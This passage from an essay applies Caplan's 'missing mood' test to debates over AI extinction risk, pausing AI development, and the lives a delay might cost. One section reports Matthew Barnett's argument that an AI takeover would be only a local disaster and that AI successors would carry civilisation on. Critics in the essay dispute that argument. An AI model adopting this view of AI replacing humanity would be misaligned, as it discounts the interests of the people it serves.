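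The bet is a poor measure of how strongly Yudkowsky believes in doom. Doubling $100 in thirteen years takes a return of 5.5% a year, so Caplan called it mainly a bet that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. His objection holds, because anyone who can borrow at less than 5.5% would do better to go to a bank, however likely they think doom is, and others may want the $100 without expecting doom at all.

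Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of his views. He had just lost two large bets, against a computer winning at Go and against Donald Trump winning the presidency. He proposed this one half as a joke, so that Caplan, who had won all of his bets, would be betting on human survival.

In 2026 Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Because less than four years remained, Colbourn is in effect paying roughly 19% interest a year or more. Few people need to borrow at that rate, so the bet makes most sense as a public demonstration. Colbourn had already accepted €10,000 from someone else in a similar bet, saying he wanted to show how serious he was. Paying to show this is better evidence of sincerity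 than looking worried.

In a postscript, Caplan added that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, as they "obviously" would if they took their view seriously. This is the missing mood argument applied to borrowing instead of sorrow, though he didn't use the phrase. It goes too far, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% should expect massive borrowing to ruin them nine times out of ten. Even people who think doom is likely may hope to prevent it, and bankruptcy wouldn't help them do that.

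### The alarm of September 2026

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He told the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons, in the Parliament elected in 2025, that there seemed to be "a general missing mood" about where AI is going, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said AI companies expect to build systems within a few years that could make all intellectual work economically redundant, even without any loss of control.

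The inference is weaker here because Bourgon was describing society in general, not speakers who had given odds of doom. Most people had never said they believed the companies' forecasts, so their calm didn't contradict their stated views. They may have thought the forecasts were hype.

In September 2026, many of them stopped being calm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He said AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity this decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

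Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* added that he considered the risk from current models low but was concerned about AI that helps to build ever more capable successors. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

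Muehlhauser had also relied on private conversations, but came away with the opposite impression. He and Coxon may both be right, since they spoke to different people five years apart, and AI became far more capable in between. But if Coxon is right about the executives, their calm is only how they present themselves in public, and outsiders can learn little from it.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). A similar post by Jan Leike when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed part of the difference to public anger about data centers and part to a cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. He noted that a cascade can spread true and false warnings equally well, so the size of the alarm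 was not evidence that Coxon's warning was more credible than the one Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gave when he left Google in 2023.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained the shock by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Many people concluded that the researchers couldn't mean it. Some suspected a publicity campaign, and others thought that anyone who truly believed this would be bombing data centers instead of posting online. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, answered them in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, though he didn't mention missing moods. He pointed out that people in this circle had been writing about the danger since the 2000s, long before they could have been trying to raise an AI company's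 share price. Many of them also think that someone will build superintelligence anyway and that a careful builder should get there first, which gives them a reason to keep working.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, took the researchers at their word and was angrier for it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accused them of building what they themselves consider a weapon of mass destruction. He doesn't think systems built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He objects to the researchers' conduct, and showing more sorrow would not answer that objection.

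Coxon's conduct is the best evidence of sincerity in the episode. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of employees who believe in the danger would give up their shares and resign in protest, but only 0.5% of those who don't believe in it would. If half of all employees are believers, a resignation raises the chance that someone believes from 50% to 91%. Staying lowers it only to 49%, because nearly everyone stays. So Coxon's departure is strong evidence that he believes in the danger, but Hubinger's decision to stay is no reason to doubt him.

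Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because a company that stops alone gives the lead to the least worried competitor. That explains why a sincere person might keep working, but it is also a convenient belief for someone who is paid so well.

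Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic later told City AM that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, had always been open about "unprecedented risks", and favored a lawful way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before the resignation that he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

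Later that month the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In the interview that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he had put that chance at 10% to 25%. Listeners can compare those two statements without judging his mood. They will also be able to compare such statements with the prospectuses that both companies must publish before selling shares to the public. As Nolan noted, these must disclose the risks, perhaps including existential ones, and a company that misleads investors in its prospectus can face legal penalties.

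## Who regrets the costs of slowing AI, or of speeding it up (2023 to 2026)

If AI can do what its developers expect, delaying it will mean that some people die whom it could have saved. Someone who wants to slow AI down should regret those deaths, and someone who wants to speed it up should regret the added risk of catastrophe. This is Caplan's original test of whether advocates have faced the downsides of what they propose, whereas the question about the calm researchers was whether they believed their own odds.

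### What a delay would cost

Some people who worry about AI have also described what would be lost by delaying it. In *The costs of caution* (2023), Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out that hopes and fears about AI rest on the same belief, that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans can do and much more. If so, the resulting progress could save countless lives and make everyone far healthier and wealthier. Cotra researches the risks of advanced AI and Piper is a journalist who has long warned about them, so neither had a motive to exaggerate that loss.

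*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) uses the same observation to argue for speed. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. In one of Yudkowsky's extinction scenarios, he notes, AI quickly invents molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells, and he says people could "just as easily" direct such technology toward curing aging. A reader signing as Aaron called this a massive overstatement, because curing aging is a narrow goal, while destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal on a large enough scale. Aaron is right that a powerful technology isn't equally likely to do good and harm. But anyone who fears AI because it will be so capable must still admit that it might also produce cures.

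The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about AI, tries to quantify the trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and counts only the interests of people now alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette.

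His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI cured aging, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom has told readers that he didn't mean a 97% risk was acceptable, since this model ignores, among other things, how much people dislike gambling with their lives. It didn't help that he headed the table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

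The second model is more useful because it covers how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year, so the expected loss from waiting that year is about 2% of the population (2.5% × 80%). The two nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years.

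The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, which makes a child as likely to die this year as a grandparent. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The model therefore predicts more than three times as many deaths in the first years of a delay as would occur. With the real death rate, rising slowly as the present population ages, the eight-month wait becomes about ten years.

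Bostrom doesn't sound sorry about the risk he is weighing. After reporting Yudkowsky and Soares's view that building superintelligence would be far worse than a death sentence for all of humanity, he adds in a footnote that only 16% of American death sentences are carried out. Under Caplan's test, this dry joke would count against him. But Bostrom also calls the dangers of AI unprecedented, and in a note above the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that a full judgment would have to include important factors he left out. In that copy he calls it "plausible" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the PDF he calls it "clear". His tone would not have helped a reader find the problem with the death rate.

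Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, admires some things about Bostrom but found Bostrom's argument abhorrent in present circumstances. In *full speed ahead*, he wrote that he was 58 and wondered whether he would reach 65 or die first in an AI apocalypse. He is much older than the average person, so he stands to gain more than most from an early cure for aging. His objection is some evidence that people care about things other than how long they can expect to live, such as whether the world goes on after them.

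### A wait of ninety days

Most of these arguments are about delays of years. In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a much shorter wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Bostrom recommends something close to this for many of his cases, reaching the new capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Häggström had criticized both Amodei and Bostrom for advocating acceleration.

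Taking the upper figure, and assuming that AI would have prevented every death in the meantime, the cost of the wait is

170,000 × 90 = 15.3 million deaths

15.3 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.19%.

So if the wait lowered the chance of extinction by 0.19 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.81%, it would be expected to save as many people now alive as would die because of it. A larger reduction would save more lives than the wait took, even without counting future generations. A supporter of the wait can feel terrible about the 15.3 million deaths and still be right to want it.

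The assumption that AI would prevent every death favors the opponents of delay. Charlie Guthmann, another of Barnett's readers, pointed out that a new drug takes at least about seven years to win approval, even if AI could invent it instantly. Researchers had connected one immune signal to Crohn's disease by about 2000, he wrote, but a drug based on it reached the market only a few years ago. This is a good reason to doubt that cures would come soon, but if AI would lead to a cure ten years later, delaying AI by 90 days would still delay that cure by 90 days. The delay does less harm only if something other than AI is holding the cure up, or if someone finds it without the dangerous kind of AI.

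Guy Raveh suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down the language models that worry people. Barnett answered that medicine depends on whole industries. He wrote that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI machines, because these needed large plants for making liquid helium, which medical research alone would not have created. He expects far more from general-purpose AI workers than from specialized tools, and thinks that what makes these workers useful also makes them dangerous. If Barnett is right, supporters of a delay have more to regret than Raveh hoped, because slowing general-purpose AI would also slow medical progress.

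How much they should regret also depends on how likely they think disaster is. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone should expect a 90-day delay to cause up to 13.8 million deaths, because there is a 90% chance that the cures would have come. Someone who puts the chance at 95% should expect fewer than 800,000. The people most certain of doom have the least reason to mourn delayed medicine. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban of unlimited duration, under which many people would die of old age, but they think superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly kill those people anyway, so to them the ban takes away very little. It is fairer to expect regret from moderates, who believe that AI will probably go well and still want to slow it down.

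### What the delay would buy

Nobody knows whether 90 days of extra work would lower the risk by 0.19 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the wait would need to remove only about a fiftieth of it to be worthwhile. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agreed with Barnett, put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. Removing all of that risk would save 820 people in expectation. If he is right, the wait would do far more harm than good, even if its supporters mourned the 15.3 million.

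Barnett says openly what would change his mind. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The arithmetic supports both judgments. A one-year delay would lose at most about 62 million lives, while cutting the risk by ten points would save 820 million in expectation. A ten-year delay would lose about 620 million lives at today's death rate (Barnett says nearly a billion, which is too high), while cutting the risk by one point would save only 82 million in expectation.

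The break-even point is about three quarters of a percentage point of risk for each year of delay. Rationalists have disagreed enormously about this exchange rate. One who favored a slowdown would wait a year to remove a tenth of a point of risk, and said two thousandths would be enough if ordinary deaths were the only cost of waiting. An opponent thought the common-sense figure was closer to a full point. They differed partly over values. The first thought most people care more about their children growing up, and about humanity having some future, than about defeating old age. The opponent pointed to how much people spend on health care and how little on preventing extinction.

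But Barnett's main disagreement with safety advocates is about facts. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would hardly reduce the risk. In his view, planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and AI will too. A reader called titotal liked this argument but thought it supported the opposite conclusion, since people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick. That reply is strong, because learning from use justifies continuing to release AI but hardly justifies releasing it faster than people can learn from it.

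### Is the cost a taboo subject?

One accelerationist who welcomed Bostrom's paper predicted that rationalists would dislike it because it broke "a major taboo". This reader wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that the community avoided giving this serious weight because it was uncomfortable. The reader didn't use Caplan's phrase but made his complaint that the other side won't consider the harm its own policy would do.

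Another reader answered that many people in the community dread AI killing them, their parents and their children, and aren't trading their families for abstract people in the far future, contrary to the accusation. Others added that a slower pace might also help the living by giving governments time to deal with unemployment or concentrated power. These replies show that safety advocates care about living people, which the accelerationist had no good reason to doubt, but not that they talk about the medicine.

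Some safety advocates clearly do regret the costs of slowing AI. Cotra and Piper wrote about those costs three years before Bostrom's paper. Lizka Vaintrob, whom Bostrom thanks for comments, urged effective altruists in *On missing moods and tradeoffs* to notice the costs of what they support. Showing that most safety advocates avoid the subject would require a count of what they have written, and nobody in the exchange offered one.

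One reader replied that people who slow AI down would not be harming anyone, only failing to prevent deaths, and that the diseases would be to blame. A factory that gives someone cancer has harmed them, the reader argued, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure has not. The accelerationist responded with the case of someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. This is a better comparison for a government ban, because a ban stops people who want to do the work, but it leaves out the reason for the ban, which is that the operation might kill everyone else in the hospital. The distinction between harming people and failing to save them also matters more for blame than for regret. A doctor who gives the last ventilator to one patient should regret the other's death, even though it wasn't murder.

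### Accelerationists who deny the cost and those who accept it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shows why the same test is hard to use on accelerationists. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and he called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" among the names he thought a decades-long campaign against technology had used. He was furious about the costs of slowing AI but showed no sorrow about the costs of speeding it up.

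But he didn't think his own policy had that cost. He has nothing to mourn if he is right that AI won't kill everyone. If he is wrong, his mistake is about AI. A listener who already knows that he dismisses the danger learns almost nothing from his cheerfulness. His investments in AI companies are a better reason to check his claims, because he had a financial motive to believe them.

Barnett is harder to classify, because he thinks extinction is unlikely but also minds the prospect of AI replacing humanity less than his critics do. He writes that this would be "an absolute disaster" for the eight billion people alive and that he shares the concern, which is the regret Caplan asks for. But he calls the disaster local and short-term, not astronomical. He argues that after an asteroid strike, Earth might never again produce a civilization that could spread through space, while after an AI takeover,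 the AI systems would probably build one themselves. He thinks it is confused to assume that only biological minds can have moral value.

Many people would find this chilling because they see the end of humanity as a loss beyond eight billion deaths, and someone who describes it as replacement seems to them to overlook that loss. But Barnett has thought about the loss and doesn't value the species as such in the way they do. His lack of grief follows from his values, not from careless thinking, as with the immigration restrictionist who gives foreigners less weight. A critic has to dispute those values or his prediction that AI would carry on something worth having.

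Several readers disagreed with Barnett. Dylan Richardson thought that AI minds might be much stranger than Barnett assumes, perhaps with only brief flashes of experience that end with each task, and that such minds would be unlikely to build a civilization. David Denkenberger argued that a future run by AI is extremely unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by humans, and that even a tiny difference would become enormous over billions of years. Barnett replied that humans will probably lose control eventually, and that preventing a takeover now would only postpone this. Denkenberger agreed that this was likely but not certain, and said that even a 1% chance of keeping control would leave the stakes astronomical.

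Denkenberger is right that Barnett needs near certainty, and nobody can forecast the next billion years with that confidence. Barnett answers that nobody should base policy on such forecasts. Guthmann thought Barnett had applied this rule to only one side, treating the harms as unknowable and the medical benefits as almost guaranteed. Barnett could fairly say that cures in the next few decades are easier to predict than the far future. But extinction could also happen in the next few decades, and his rule gives no reason to ignore that possibility.

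### A mood found missing in 2023

Caplan's phrase came up in an online debate about pausing AI that effective altruists held in September 2023. One contributor argued that a pause would probably backfire, because safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, while less careful countries and illegal laboratories kept going. Computer chips would also keep improving, so AI might leap ahead dangerously once the pause ended.

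A commenter replied that the author's skepticism about a pause had a missing mood. The commenter found the author's reasons plausible, but said the author didn't seem conflicted and didn't look for other ways to buy time. The commenter said it would be reassuring to hear some sympathy for milder measures, such as keeping the most capable models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) private or regulating models that fail tests for dangerous abilities.

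Another reader thought people had begun to stretch the concept too far. It was meant, this reader wrote, to detect motivated reasoning, as when someone announces with glee that Lithuanians are genetically bad at chess. The author believed that AI was on course to be safe and that a pause could push it off course. To someone who believes that, the reader argued, a pause is like a bomb, and they owe the people throwing it neither sympathy nor a better design. A third reader argued more gently that people should sound sorry if they desperately want more time for safety research but think a pause won't provide it. The author thought the research was already going well, so not sounding sorry was consistent with that view.

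This defense is convincing on the question of mood. The first commenter partly conceded it, writing that "missing mood" might not be the right concept, but still found the essay one-sided. That criticism was fair, but an essay written for one side of a debate usually leaves out the other side's case, so its one-sidedness is poor evidence of how its author reached the conclusion.

The commenter's list of milder measures was more productive, because the author's answers showed how far the disagreement went, which an expression of regret could not have done. The author thought regulation based on dangerous-capability tests sounded good, as did Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers liable if an AI's abilities suddenly grow very fast. The author also didn't oppose American efforts to slow other countries down, depending on the details, but was inclined to favor publishing model weights. The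 first commenter had also written four comments on the substance of the essay, and was dismayed when readers voted the one about mood to the top.
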